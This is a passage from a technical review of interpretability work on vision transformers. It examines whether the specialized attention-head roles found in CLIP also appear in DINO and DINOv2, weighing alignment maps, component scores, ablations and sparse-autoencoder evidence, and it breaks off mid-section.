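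The directions seem to be stable. Gentile and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-L/14 further on flowers, pets or birds, and the directions in its late heads changed very little. Most of the changes matched the new subject, such as directions for particular flowers.

A head's weights show only what it can add, so its outputs are needed to see what it does add. A strong direction $v_j$ has no effect if no token has a component along $u_j$, or if the class token never attends to the tokens that do.

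## Carrying text labels over to DINO and DINOv2

DINO and DINOv2 have no text network, so nothing in their training connects a head's output to words. To make that connection, Balasubramanian and colleagues learn linear maps from the output of each component (an attention head or the feed-forward part of a layer) into CLIP's image-text space, where CLIP's text network can describe it.

The descriptions of single components are not very accurate. In the one network where the researchers had reference labels, fewer than one description in five matched them. Removing groups of components gives better evidence. When the researchers removed ten components associated with location, DINO's error rate in the worst group of Waterbirds photographs fell from 20.0% to 8.9%. DINO therefore seems to have components that carry information about the background, although the researchers needed CLIP to find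 them.

### Splitting the output automatically

Gandelsman and colleagues worked out the sum of direct contributions by hand for CLIP. Other transformers combine their tokens in different ways, so Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote an algorithm, RepDecompose, that finds the sum for any of them. It uses the computational graph, a record of the operations that produced the final representation. The algorithm follows this record backwards and keeps a list of terms that always add up to the representation. In an ordinary vision transformer, it treats the operations as follows:

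- Layer normalization subtracts the token's mean $\mu$ and divides by its spread $\sigma$. The algorithm takes both as fixed numbers for the image, so with $n$ terms, each term $x$ becomes $(x - \mu/n)/\sigma$.
- Where a layer adds its result to the residual stream, the terms of both join one list.
- A matrix multiplies each term separately, and every term receives an equal share of any constant that the layer adds.
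- Placing the outputs of 12 heads end to end is the same as adding 12 long vectors, each of which is zero outside one head's 64 entries.
- A head's weighted sum over tokens becomes one term per token.

The algorithm stops when it reaches a nonlinear operation, such as the softmax that produces the attention weights. It also stops at the input of each component, so it returns only direct contributions, as the original method for CLIP does.

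The analysis covers the last five layers of DINO and DINOv2 at size Base. In each model, these layers have 65 components: 60 heads and five feed-forward parts. One more vector holds everything from the earlier layers.

### Removing layers from the end

The decomposition is useful even without a map to CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues mean-ablated whole layers, from the last layer back to the first, and tracked ImageNet accuracy.

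CLIP and DINOv2 dropped quickly to zero once the last few layers were removed. DINO declined slowly and reached zero only after losing more than half of its layers. The same was true of DeiT, Swin and MaxViT (which mixes attention with convolutions), all trained on ImageNet labels. The first few layers contributed little in any network.

DINOv2 shows the sudden collapse even though it was trained without captions, so captions cannot be necessary for it. Category labels are not necessary for the slow decline, since DINO was trained without them and still shows it. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that networks trained on ImageNet encode useful features redundantly across their layers.

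They count DINOv2 as a network not trained on ImageNet, although its training set includes ImageNet's images. It would be more accurate to say that the slow decline occurs in networks trained on ImageNet alone. The cause might be the amount or variety of the data. The released DINOv2 Base network was also trained to copy the giant one, which could have affected where it stores category information.

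If DINO does repeat the same information across layers, several of its components probably share any given role, so removing one may change very little. This is one reason to be wary of giving each head a single label.

### One map for each component

Let $c_i$ be the contribution of component $i$ to DINO's output for an image, and $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ the vector that CLIP's image network produces for the same image. CompAlign, the alignment algorithm, learns a separate linear map $f_i$ for every component, so that the mapped contributions add up to something that points in the same direction as CLIP's vector:

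$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \big\lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I \big\rVert_F$$

The first part is the cosine distance between the two vectors, averaged over images. The second part penalizes each map for deviating from orthogonality. An orthogonal map rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the weight $\lambda$ is 1/768. Training needs images but no labels or captions.

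The penalty is there because an unrestricted map could change which property a component seems to represent. Suppose a head's output varies with shape by 3 units and with texture by 1. A map that multiplies the texture direction by 10 would make the head look like a texture head. To rule this out, Balasubramanian and colleagues ask for two conditions:

- Within a component, if $\lVert u \rVert \le \lVert v \rVert$, then $\lVert f_i(u) \rVert \le \lVert f_i(v) \rVert$.
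- Between components, if $\lVert u \rVert \le \lVert v \rVert$, then $\lVert f_i(u) \rVert \le \lVert f_j(v) \rVert$.

In other words, the maps must preserve the order of lengths. They prove that only scaled orthogonal maps can do this, and that all the maps must share one scale:

1. Take two vectors $u$ and $v$ of equal length. Each is at most as long as the other, so by the condition within a component, $f_i(u)$ and $f_i(v)$ are also equally long. The map therefore stretches every direction by the same factor, and $\lVert f_i(u) \rVert = c_i \lVert u \rVert$.
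2. Apply the condition between components to a vector and itself, in both directions. This gives $\lVert f_i(u) \rVert = \lVert f_j(u) \rVert$, so all the factors equal one constant $c$.
3. A dot product depends only on lengths, because $u \cdot v = \tfrac14\left(\lVert u+v \rVert^2 - \lVert u-v \rVert^2\right)$. A map that multiplies all lengths by $c$ must therefore multiply all dot products by $c^2$, which means that $f_i^{\top} f_i = c^2 I$.

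The loss sets the constant to 1. This does not affect the first part of the loss, since cosine distance does not depend on the length of the sum.

Orthogonality keeps the strengths of the head's directions in the right order, but it doesn't ensure that the directions get the right labels. In the example, a rotation could send the head's shape direction to CLIP's texture direction and vice versa. The strengths would still be 3 and 1, and the conditions would still hold, but the label would be wrong. Only the first part of the loss ties directions to meanings, and it uses only the sum of all components.

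That leaves some room for error. Because oranges are orange, a component that separates oranges from other fruit can help reproduce the colour information in CLIP's vector, even if it doesn't respond to colour in anything else. A component that measures hue directly could do the same, and if both exist, the loss doesn't determine which one supplies CLIP's colour direction.

### How often the labels are right

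Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the labels in DeiT-B/16, which has its own classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The classifier has a vector for each category in DeiT's space, so these vectors can be compared with a component's output without a map. They used TextSpan with these vectors to pick the ten categories that best described the variation in each component. Then they mapped the components to CLIP's space and picked ten categories again, using CLIP's text vectors for the category names.

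| Alignment method | Labels that match exactly (%) | Cosine distance from CLIP's vector |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 8.0 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 15.5 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with penalty | 18.5 | 0.17 |

Separate maps nearly double the match rate, and the penalty adds 3 points. Two random lists of ten from 1,000 categories would match about 1% of the time, so the maps carry over real information. Still, more than eight in ten labels differ from the reference.

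For one component, all ten entries in the reference list were domestic or indoor, including a wardrobe, a medicine cabinet, a desk, a library and a bathtub. The full method's list shared the bathtub, the dining table and the shoji screen (a Japanese room divider), and came close with a filing cabinet and a bookstore. But it also included a snorkel, a red wolf, a Norwich terrier and a kind of mushroom, so a reader might guess that the component was related to interiors but would not be sure.

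The exact match rate is a harsh measure, because labeling a medicine cabinet as a filing cabinet counts as a complete miss. But the test covers only object categories, so it doesn't show whether a label such as "red" or "striped" would be correct.

There is no such check for DINO or DINOv2. One could be done by training a linear classifier on their frozen outputs and using its category vectors in the same way as DeiT's. The training settings were loosely tuned on DeiT and then reused for the other networks, so the maps for DINO and DINOv2 may well be worse.

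### A score in place of a fixed role

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that one component often encodes several properties and that several components often encode the same property. So they score every component on every property instead of giving each component one role.

They describe a property by a few example texts. Pattern, for instance, is "spotted pattern", "striped pattern" and three others. CLIP's text network turns these into vectors, and the algorithm makes the vectors perpendicular to one another, which gives directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$. The score of component $i$ is

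$$s_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{corr}\Big(b_j \cdot f_i(c_i),\;\; b_j \cdot \sum_m f_m(c_m)\Big)$$

where the correlation runs over images. A component scores high if its output rises and falls with the whole representation along the directions of that property.

The score doesn't measure how much a component contributes. Suppose that, along one direction, the whole representation has the values 3, 1, −1 and −3 for four images. Component A contributes 2, 0, 0 and −2, component B contributes 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, and other components supply the rest. A accounts for 60% of the variation and B for only 10%, but B ranks higher because its correlation with the whole representation is 1 and A's is 0.95. A weak component can therefore rank above a strong one even though removing the weak one would have little effect.

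The score compares each component with a sum that includes it, so even unrelated components get a positive score on average. If all 65 components and the vector for the earlier layers varied independently and by equal amounts, each would have a correlation of about 0.12 with the total. Only scores well above that suggest a role.

### Rank correlations are not a measure of ability

To test the score, Balasubramanian and colleagues compared it with a second score, which measures how well a component could find images that CLIP matches with a text. For each example text and each image, they computed the text's similarity to the component's mapped output and to CLIP's own image vector. They then correlated these two similarities across images and averaged the correlations over the texts of a property.

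They then ranked the components by each score and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Property | Example texts | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Blue, green, red, yellow, black, white | 0.663 | 0.751 |
| Texture | Rough, smooth, furry, sleek, slimy, spiky, glossy | 0.657 | 0.614 |
| Animal | Camel, elephant, giraffe, cat, dog, zebra, cheetah | 0.781 | 0.875 |
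| Person | Face, head, man, woman, human, arms, legs | 0.742 | 0.714 |
| Location | Sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky, marsh | 0.833 | 0.857 |
| Pattern | Spotted, striped, polka dot, plain, checkered | 0.680 | 0.597 |
| Shape | Triangular, rectangular, circular, octagon | 0.706 | 0.510 |
| Average | | 0.723 | 0.703 |

The table shows how closely two ways of ranking each network's components agree, which is different from how well the network encodes a feature. DINOv2's rank correlation of 0.510 for shape means that the two rankings agree only moderately, and it doesn't show that DINOv2 is poor at shape. If many components encoded shape about equally well, tiny differences would decide their order, and the correlation could be low even in a network that was excellent at shape. Likewise, the correlation could be high in a network with only a trace of shape information if both scores put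 the same few components on top.

Four texts are also too few to describe shape well. Few photographs show an octagon, and most objects in ImageNet don't fit any of the four well. The researchers say they chose the texts arbitrarily.

The high figures also call for some caution, because the two scores use the same maps and texts. One score compares a component with the sum of the mapped contributions, and the other compares it with CLIP's vector. The maps were trained to make that sum resemble CLIP's vector, and in DeiT the cosine similarity between the two is 0.83. Some agreement between the scores is therefore expected, and if a map gave a component the wrong meaning, both scores could contain the same mistake.

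The table supports only the conclusion that the choice between these two scores matters little for location and animals, and rather more for pattern and shape in DINOv2. The researchers also ranked the properties within each component, and the two scores agreed about as well on those rankings, at 0.714 for DINO and 0.716 for DINOv2, but only 0.531 for DeiT.

### Pointing to a named object

The mapped contributions also split by token, as CLIP's own contributions do. Balasubramanian and colleagues used this to outline objects in ImageNet images from the category name. The results for DINO were:

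| Method applied to DINO | Pixels correct (%) | Overlap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 70.5 | 43.1 | 74.8 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 73.1 | 45.4 | 80.8 |
| Mapped contributions | 75.8 | 48.6 | 81.1 |

The mapped contributions score highest, though their lead in average precision is tiny. A category name can evidently be used to find roughly the right part of an image, even in a network trained without text. But DINO's attention already favours the main object without any text, so a map that marked the main object whatever the name might also score fairly well. The test would be harder if it used images that contain several kinds of object, with a different name each time.

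### CLIP as the ruler

Every label and score depends on CLIP, which supplies both the target for the maps and the texts that describe the result. The method therefore uses CLIP to measure DINO while also comparing the two networks. This dependence matters most if one wants to know which roles exist without language.

The method can therefore miss things. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the concepts that activate in different vision networks, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, which was trained with captions. The concepts active only in DINOv2 concerned depth, perspective and geometry, such as corners, the top face of a box or the brim of a dome. CLIP is a different network from SigLIP, but if its vectors also contain little of this information, the maps need not preserve it in a recognisable form. A DINOv2 head devoted to perspective might then seem to have no role, or be labelled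 as something that tends to occur with perspective.

Labels carried over from CLIP can also reflect CLIP's categories rather than DINOv2's. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a single feature in CLIP that responds to accidents, whether in photographs of crashed cars and planes or in cartoons. In DINOv2, several features responded to separate visual details, such as crumpled metal, but none covered accidents in every style. CLIP's vector for a crash contains "accident", so a map trained to carry DINOv2's output into CLIP's space can lower its loss by sending the component for crumpled metal in that direction. The component would then be labeled "accident", although this evidence suggests that DINOv2 has no single feature for accidents.

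There is also a mismatch within CLIP, because the maps are trained to match its image vectors while the labels come from its text vectors. These two kinds of vector occupy separate cones in the shared space, according to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which also uses linear maps to read other vision networks through CLIP. The component score is fairly robust to this separation because a correlation ignores any constant offset. Differences in how the image and text vectors spread around their averages would still affect the score.

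Balasubramanian and colleagues introduced a further bias by computing the scores on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images they used to fit the maps. The more than 60 maps have several hundred thousand weights each, so they could fit accidental patterns in those images, and the scores would then include those patterns. The orthogonality penalty and the limit of at most one pass through the images both reduce the problem, but they could easily have avoided it by fitting the maps on ImageNet's much larger training set.

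New ImageNet images would not fully solve the problem, because animals, backgrounds and colours occur in typical combinations in ImageNet, and a map can rely on these combinations on new images too. Gentile and colleagues make a similar objection to all methods that label components from their outputs on a dataset, since the labels reflect the biases of the data. Their alternative reads the weights directly, but it still needs a text network in the same space, so it can't be applied to DINO without changes.

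*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses two kinds of target, neither of which needs CLIP, to trace which parts of DINO lead to each category. The first replaces the text vector with the average of DINO's own vectors for images of that category. The second is built from the internal features that respond most to the category. The same idea could work for colour or location, given images sorted by those properties. It would take more work than typing "red color", and someone would have to make sure that the red images didn't all show the same few things.

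### Finding images in the network's own space

Balasubramanian and colleagues answer part of this objection with an experiment in which they search for images that resemble a reference image in one property. They want components that are specific to that property, so they rank each component by its score for the property minus its highest score for any other. In a search by location, a component that scores 0.6 for location and 0.5 for colour has a gap of 0.1, so it ranks below one that scores 0.4 for location and 0.1 for everything else, which has a gap of 0.3.

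They add up the original contributions of the chosen components, without applying the maps, and retrieve the images with the most similar sums. For a leopard-print handbag, the components for pattern retrieved leopards, while those for fabric retrieved bags made of similar glossy material. The paper shows further examples for DINO and DINOv2.

Since the comparison takes place in the network's own space, the researchers conclude that the specialization does not result from the alignment with CLIP. This is right, although the map can still give a component a misleading name. The map doesn't change the component's original output, so if the sum puts images of a handbag and a leopard close together, the network itself must represent something that they share.

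The researchers still used CLIP to choose the components, so the search can only find specialization in properties that CLIP's texts describe. It also doesn't show whether the chosen components are the most specialized ones in the network. The researchers tuned the number of components for each image, usually to around three for networks of this size, until the results resembled the reference image in some way but not overall. With that much freedom, we would expect a few good examples even if the scores were only roughly right.

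The experiment makes it credible that DINO has components of this kind, but it doesn't show how common they are or how often the CLIP score finds them. A comparison with random sets of three components would help a lot, as would a numerical result over many reference images with human-assigned labels for colour or pattern.

### Removing location components

The Waterbirds test also takes place in the network's own space. Balasubramanian and colleagues rebuilt the dataset, leaving out background photographs that already had birds in them. In each network, they chose ten components that scored high for location but not for the category "bird", and replaced their contributions with the averages over the dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this replacement.

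| Group | DINO | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 98.5 → 94.4 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 92.0 → 81.4 |
| Waterbirds on land | 80.0 → 91.1 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 50.7 → 74.6 |
| Landbirds on water | 83.2 → 94.3 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 53.4 → 74.4 |
| Landbirds on land | 98.2 → 95.6 | 100.0 → 99.7 | 94.8 → 85.7 |
| Worst group | 80.0 → 91.1 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 50.7 → 74.4 |
| Average of the groups | 90.0 → 93.8 | 98.3 → 98.6 | 72.7 → 79.0 |

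In DINO, accuracy rises by 11 points in both groups with a misleading background and falls slightly in both groups with a matching background, as expected when a classifier loses access to the background. The results don't fit general damage to the network, which would lower accuracy in every group, or a shift towards answering "waterbird", which would raise accuracy for waterbirds on land but lower it for landbirds on water.

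Balasubramanian and colleagues report no comparison with removing ten random components. In Gandelsman and colleagues' test, removing random heads could also improve CLIP's accuracy on its worst group, so some of DINO's gain might have come from removing almost any ten components. But random removal would have to be unusually selective to produce the whole pattern.

CLIP gains the most in its worst group but loses 9 to 11 points where the background matches. It may have depended more on the background there, or the ten components may also have carried some information about the birds. CLIP's figures here are not directly comparable with those of Gandelsman and colleagues, who used the original dataset and chose the heads differently.

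DINOv2 already classified 96.7% of its worst group correctly before any components were removed, so it had little room to improve. Its 1.1-point gain is in the right direction but is weak evidence that it has location components. It may also have clear location components that it hardly uses to classify birds. A better test would be a task in which the network has to recognise the place. Removing the location components should then lower accuracy, as it did when Madasu and colleagues disabled location heads in CLIP.

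The three label-trained networks also improved in their worst groups, by about 4 to 8 points.

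## Which CLIP head roles recur without language

DINO and DINOv2 have counterparts to several of CLIP's head roles, but mostly as groups of components that share a role. The evidence is strongest for location and weaker for colour, shape, texture, pattern, animals and people. Some of this weaker evidence comes from methods that don't use CLIP.

It is only a conjecture that the roles for letters, counting and geo-location need captions, because Balasubramanian and colleagues did not score DINO's components on these three. Studies of whole networks and of features, rather than heads, give some hints. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that large networks trained on web images without captions scored close to CLIP on questions about text in images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens,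 Chao and colleagues, 2025) reports features for particular countries in CLIP but nothing comparable in DINOv2.

### The roles one by one

The table uses three verdicts. "Recurs" would mean a single head's output mainly follows the property. "Recurs, spread" means several components carry it together. "Not tested" means Balasubramanian and colleagues did not score the property.

| CLIP head role | In DINO or DINOv2 | Main evidence besides the component scores |
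|---|---|---|
| Location | Recurs, spread | Removing ten components makes DINO rely less on backgrounds |
| Pattern | Recurs, spread | A few components retrieve images with a similar pattern |
| Colour | Recurs, spread | Colour features that DINOv2 shares with other networks |
| Shape | Recurs, spread | Separate directions for shape in a fine-tuned DINOv2 |
| Texture | Recurs, spread | A grass-texture feature that DINOv2 shares with other networks |
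| Animals | Recurs, spread | DINOv2 features for animal faces and their parts |
| People | Recurs, spread | DINO heads that attend to faces |
| Letters | Not tested | Networks trained without captions can support text reading |
| Counting | Not tested | Shared features for groups, but not for numbers |
| Geo-location | Not tested in heads | Country features vanish in DINOv2 |
| Objects, seasons | Not tested | – |

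No CLIP head role can be said to recur without qualification in self-supervised vision transformers. One reason is that Balasubramanian and colleagues scored every component on every property and then used groups of about three or ten, so they did not test whether a single head could fill a role alone.

Networks trained with captions also spread a property across several heads. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 has at least five heads that deal mainly with colour, and by one count few heads in the Base network have a clear role. Balasubramanian and colleagues found the same spreading in Swin and MaxViT, which learn from labels. In those two networks, each component responds weakly to any given property, but several together encode it well. CLIP and DINO may therefore differ only in degree, and a fair comparison would use the Base size of CLIP.

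In models trained without language, people are the subject that comes closest to having a dedicated head. Yamamoto and colleagues found about two heads per small DINO network that attend mostly to faces. But these heads also respond to other things that stand out, and attention alone doesn't show what information they output.

### Features found without CLIP

A sparse autoencoder can find features in DINOv2 without a text network. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* trains one shared list of 6,144 features on the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a label-trained ViT. At each training step, the method encodes one network's output as a few active features and reconstructs the outputs of all three networks from them.

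To see which features the networks share, the researchers counted how often each feature was active in each network. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's activations that come from network $i$, its firing entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 3} \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i$$

A feature scores 1 if it is active equally often in all three networks, $\log 2 / \log 3 \approx 0.63$ if it is active equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. The measured scores cluster around 1 and 0.6, with more than 1,000 features near 1 and few near 0.

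The important shared features include yellow, blue, curves, crosses, brown grass, thin wiry objects and dogs' faces. The label-trained ViT has them too, so a model can learn them without captions or self-supervision. These shared features are the best evidence obtained without CLIP that the properties behind several of CLIP's head roles exist in DINOv2.

Equal counts don't guarantee that a feature means the same thing in every network, because it could be active on different patches in each. The researchers therefore also measured the share of each feature's activations on patches where it is active in all three networks. The average was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the label-trained ViT and 27% for DINOv2, so SigLIP and the label-trained network may have more in common with each other than with DINOv2.

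These figures don't show that, although it would fit the attention maps, where label-trained networks resemble CLIP. The number of three-way matches is the same whichever network you start from. If a feature has 30 of them and is active on 100 patches in SigLIP and 120 in DINOv2, the shares are 30% and 25%. The share is lower in DINOv2 only because the feature is active on more patches there. Counting matches between two networks at a time would test the idea properly.

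Training an autoencoder on three networks at once also favours features that all three can use. Only 26% of the shared features had a close match in an autoencoder trained on DINOv2 alone, and 23% in one trained on SigLIP alone.

Autoencoders for DINOv2 alone find more specific features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a cluster for parts of animals' faces, such as ears, eyebrows and cheeks, among 16,000 features of DINOv2 Base with registers. For rabbits, it finds separate features for the ears, body, face and paws. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) finds that segmentation relies on features for borders, and depth estimation on three families of depth cues. Classification uses what the paper calls "Elsewhere" concepts, which it describes as a kind of learned negation.

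Some of these features don't match any role researchers have named in CLIP, so the table of roles leaves them out.

A feature is a direction in a token, though, and many heads could contribute to it. Features have not yet been linked to heads, but a simple test would be to project each head's output onto a feature's direction, such as the one for yellow, and see whether one head contributes most of the feature or many heads contribute a little each.

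### The dimension of head outputs

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* compares head outputs across encoders without first labeling the heads. The researchers ran 80,000 ImageNet images through five Large networks and estimated how many dimensions each head's output occupies.

The table gives two measures of the dimension of a head's outputs, each averaged over the heads in a layer. The linear dimension is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The nonlinear dimension is calculated from the distances between each output and its two nearest neighbours, so it can account for curvature. For points along a circle, the linear dimension is 2 but the nonlinear dimension is 1.

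| Network | Training signal | Linear, last layer | Nonlinear, last layer | Nonlinear, highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | Captions | 60.2 | 19.1 | 30.5 |
| CLIP | Captions | 60.4 | 20.3 | 31.2 |
| BLIP | Captions | 50.1 | 15.1 | 25.1 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 62.6 | 14.6 | 27.4 |
| ViT | Category labels | 61.6 | 24.2 | 34.5 |

In all five networks, the nonlinear dimension rises towards the middle layers and falls near the end. Training on captions doesn't explain the differences between the networks well, because BLIP, which was also trained on images and text, is closer to DINOv2 than to CLIP in the last layer.

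A low dimension is consistent with a head being specialized but doesn't show that it is, since fifteen dimensions could describe fifteen shades of colour or fifteen unrelated things. The gap between the linear and nonlinear dimensions may matter more for labelling. In DINOv2's last layer, the linear dimension is more than four times the nonlinear one, compared with about three times in CLIP. TextSpan and the maps into CLIP's space are both linear, so they may describe DINOv2's heads less well, even where those heads have clear roles.

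For OpenCLIP, the researchers also labelled only the strongest direction in each late head and compared those labels with TextSpan's labels for the whole head. The letters head had the best agreement of all 64, almost five standard deviations above a typical match. Agreement was also high for the location head in layer 21 (2.7 standard deviations), but not for a scenery head in layer 20 (0.02). So a single direction captures most of the role of some heads, but other heads need many directions.

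When each head's main directions on ImageNet were compared with those on 13 other image datasets, early heads had nearly the same directions for every dataset, but in the late layers only a few heads stood out for each. OpenCLIP's numbers head stood out for both MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers), as one would expect if its label is right.

### Do a few heads do the work?

The same study tested specialization more directly by setting every component to zero except 5% of the heads, about 19 of 384. It chose these heads by how closely they follow the network's output, by their accuracy on labelled examples of the task, or at random. In a further test, it kept all the heads and tuned one weight for each. These are the accuracies in percent:

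| Task | Network | Whole network | Heads that follow the output | Heads chosen for the task | Random heads | All heads, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | OpenCLIP | 54 | 74 | 85 | 25 | 97 |
| | DINOv2 | 65 | 62 | 55 | 24 | 93 |
| House numbers | OpenCLIP | 41 | 48 | 53 | 24 | 70 |
| | DINOv2 | 23 | 19 | 27 | 14 | 48 |
| Traffic signs | OpenCLIP | 56 | 55 | 55 | 20 | 75 |
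| | DINOv2 | 29 | 21 | 36 | 10 | 66 |
| Textures | OpenCLIP | 63 | 59 | 59 | 29 | 69 |
| | DINOv2 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 30 | 76 |

In OpenCLIP, 19 heads recognise handwritten digits far better than the whole network does. In DINOv2, the chosen heads do worse than the whole network, but tuning the weights of all the heads raises accuracy to 93%. DINOv2's heads evidently hold plenty of information about digits, and it seems to be spread across more heads than in OpenCLIP.

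That contrast may come from how the models were tested rather than from training on captions. The researchers compared OpenCLIP's image outputs with texts naming the digits, but DINOv2 has no text network, so they compared its outputs with the average output for each digit. OpenCLIP's low starting score may come from a poor match between texts and images, which selecting heads can partly repair. The label-trained ViT, tested with averages like DINOv2, also gained little from selecting heads on handwritten digits (75% to 77%).

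The texture result probably doesn't show that DINOv2 has texture heads. Although 19 heads nearly match the whole network, heads chosen without any reference to textures do equally well, so these heads are probably just informative in general. Traffic signs give a better hint of specialization, because the heads chosen for that task beat both the whole network and the heads that follow its output. Signs differ in colour and shape as well as in their symbols, so these heads may have nothing to do with digits or letters.

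### Letters and the effect of captions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained a CLIP and a DINO ViT-B/16 on the same 10 million web images for 20 epochs each, giving only CLIP the captions. They trained linear probes on both networks and connected each network to LLaVA-1.5, a language model that takes images as input. All scores are accuracies in percent.

| Test | CLIP | DINO |
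|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flower species | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| General questions | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| Questions about documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 |
| Questions about text in images | 47.5 | 40.0 |

With the images held fixed, CLIP leads by 7.5 points on text in images. It has no such lead on documents and charts, but those questions are multiple-choice, and both scores may be only a little above guessing. Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help with fine distinctions between categories. The results for cars and birds are consistent with this, but those for flowers are not.

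They also looked for pairs of images that score as similar in one network but not in the other. The pairs similar only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or the same text, while those similar only in DINO tended to share colours and styles. This supports the conclusion that a network can learn about colour without captions. It is also a little surprising, because DINO is usually trained on images with shifted colours, which should encourage it to ignore colour. The comparison used the same similarity cut-offs for both networks, although a similarity of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in each.

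Fan and colleagues separated the effect of captions from the possible effect of text within images, which is common in web images but rare in ImageNet photographs. They trained DINOv2 on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, a dataset built for training CLIP, and called the resulting networks Web-DINO. They also trained CLIP on the same images with their captions. For one experiment, they used an image-text model to select images that contain any text (50.3%) and those that show charts, tables or documents (1.3%).

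Every network in the next table has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion images, counting repeats. The smallest dataset has about 26 million images, so the network trained on it processed each one roughly 77 times. Fan and colleagues tested the networks by freezing them and training a language model to answer questions using their output.

| Network | Images used | Text and charts, average | Charts | Text in photographs | All questions |
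|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All | 36.1 | 32.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Web-DINO | All | 26.8 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Web-DINO | With any text | 33.2 | 31.4 | 51.3 | 53.4 |
| Web-DINO | Charts and documents | 40.4 | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.7 |

The top two rows use the same images, so their 9.3-point gap comes from the training method, including the captions. The three Web-DINO rows use the same method, so their differences come from the images. Choosing training images that contain text closes about two thirds of the gap, and choosing charts and documents more than closes it, so captions are not necessary for this ability.

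Captions may still help, because Fan and colleagues did not train CLIP on the selected images, and it might have improved too. The selection also relied on a model that had learned from text, so some language entered through the choice of data. The gain in the last row is much larger on charts (24.2 points) than on text in photographs (3.6 points). On text in photographs, which is closer to what CLIP's letters head responds to, CLIP originally led by only 3.4 points.

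Scale can also make up for the lack of captions. CLIP's scores mostly stopped improving above 3 billion parameters, while Web-DINO's kept rising up to 7 billion. After training on 8 billion images, the largest Web-DINO had closed the gap to CLIP on text and charts, even with unfiltered training images. Networks trained only on ImageNet did worse and didn't improve with size.

These results make the released DINO and DINOv2 models poorly suited to testing how captions affect the recognition of letters. DINOv2 ViT-g scores 21.2 on text and charts, while the largest Web-DINO scores 55.1 at the same image resolution. The Web-DINO model is much larger and was trained on different images, but it had no captions either. If DINOv2 turned out to have no head for letters, its training data could easily be the reason.

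High scores don't establish that Web-DINO has a letters head, because the language model does much of the reading. The vision network only has to preserve letter shapes in its output, which dozens of heads could do together. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* finds text features that are mostly specific to SigLIP, some of which respond both to a thing and to text about it. Captions could plausibly create that link, even if learning letter shapes doesn't require them.

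### Counting

The descriptions that Gandelsman and colleagues list for CLIP's counting head include both groups of people and written numbers, which look very different. Training with captions encourages the network to connect a group of three dogs with a written 3, since people use number words for both. Training on images alone does not obviously encourage this connection.

DINOv2 might have separate heads for quantity and digits. Its digit results concern only the written symbols. The closest evidence for quantity is a feature for the faces of animals in a group, which *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* reports in all three of its networks. But telling a group from a single animal is much easier than telling four animals from five.

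Fan and colleagues' results don't answer this question either. The 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO, trained on all the images, scores slightly higher than CLIP on questions that depend on visual detail (56.4 against 55.0), but these scores are averages across several skills.

A direct test could use images of one to ten copies of an object, keeping the total area they cover constant so that area doesn't reveal the number. A linear probe on each head would show whether information about quantity is concentrated in a few heads. Running the same probes on images of written digits would show whether the same heads encode both quantity and digits in a model trained without captions.

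### Geo-location

Geo-location is the only property that a study looked for in DINOv2 and did not find. Stevens and colleagues trained separate sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2, with 24,576 features each. One CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the tile pattern of the Copacabana pavement, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to the Brandenburg Gate, Germany's national team uniforms and Oktoberfest.

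They then searched DINOv2 for a Brazil feature. The best candidate was active on the Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. They found no comparable feature for any country.

Captions are a natural explanation. The flag and the pavement don't look much alike, but people write "Brazil" under both. DINOv2's training on single images doesn't connect them unless they often appear in the same photograph.

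Still, the search was manual, and CLIP and DINOv2 differ in their training images. An autoencoder can split a property across several features or miss it, so one failed search doesn't prove that the information is absent. I expect a linear probe could recover a photograph's country from DINOv2 fairly often, using vegetation, buildings and road markings. That would show that DINOv2 encodes the information, but not that it has a single feature for a country.

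The absence of country features is also weak evidence about the rest of CLIP's geo-location role. CLIP's geo-location head in layer 21 has descriptions such as the Arizona desert, and a network can separate deserts from forests by appearance alone. DINO's location components may do some of this, because Balasubramanian and colleagues chose them with texts such as "desert", "forest" and "beach". Grouping places that look different but share a name probably depends on captions.

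### An experiment that would settle it

The training half of the experiment needs at least three networks of the same size, trained on the same images with the same crops and colour changes:

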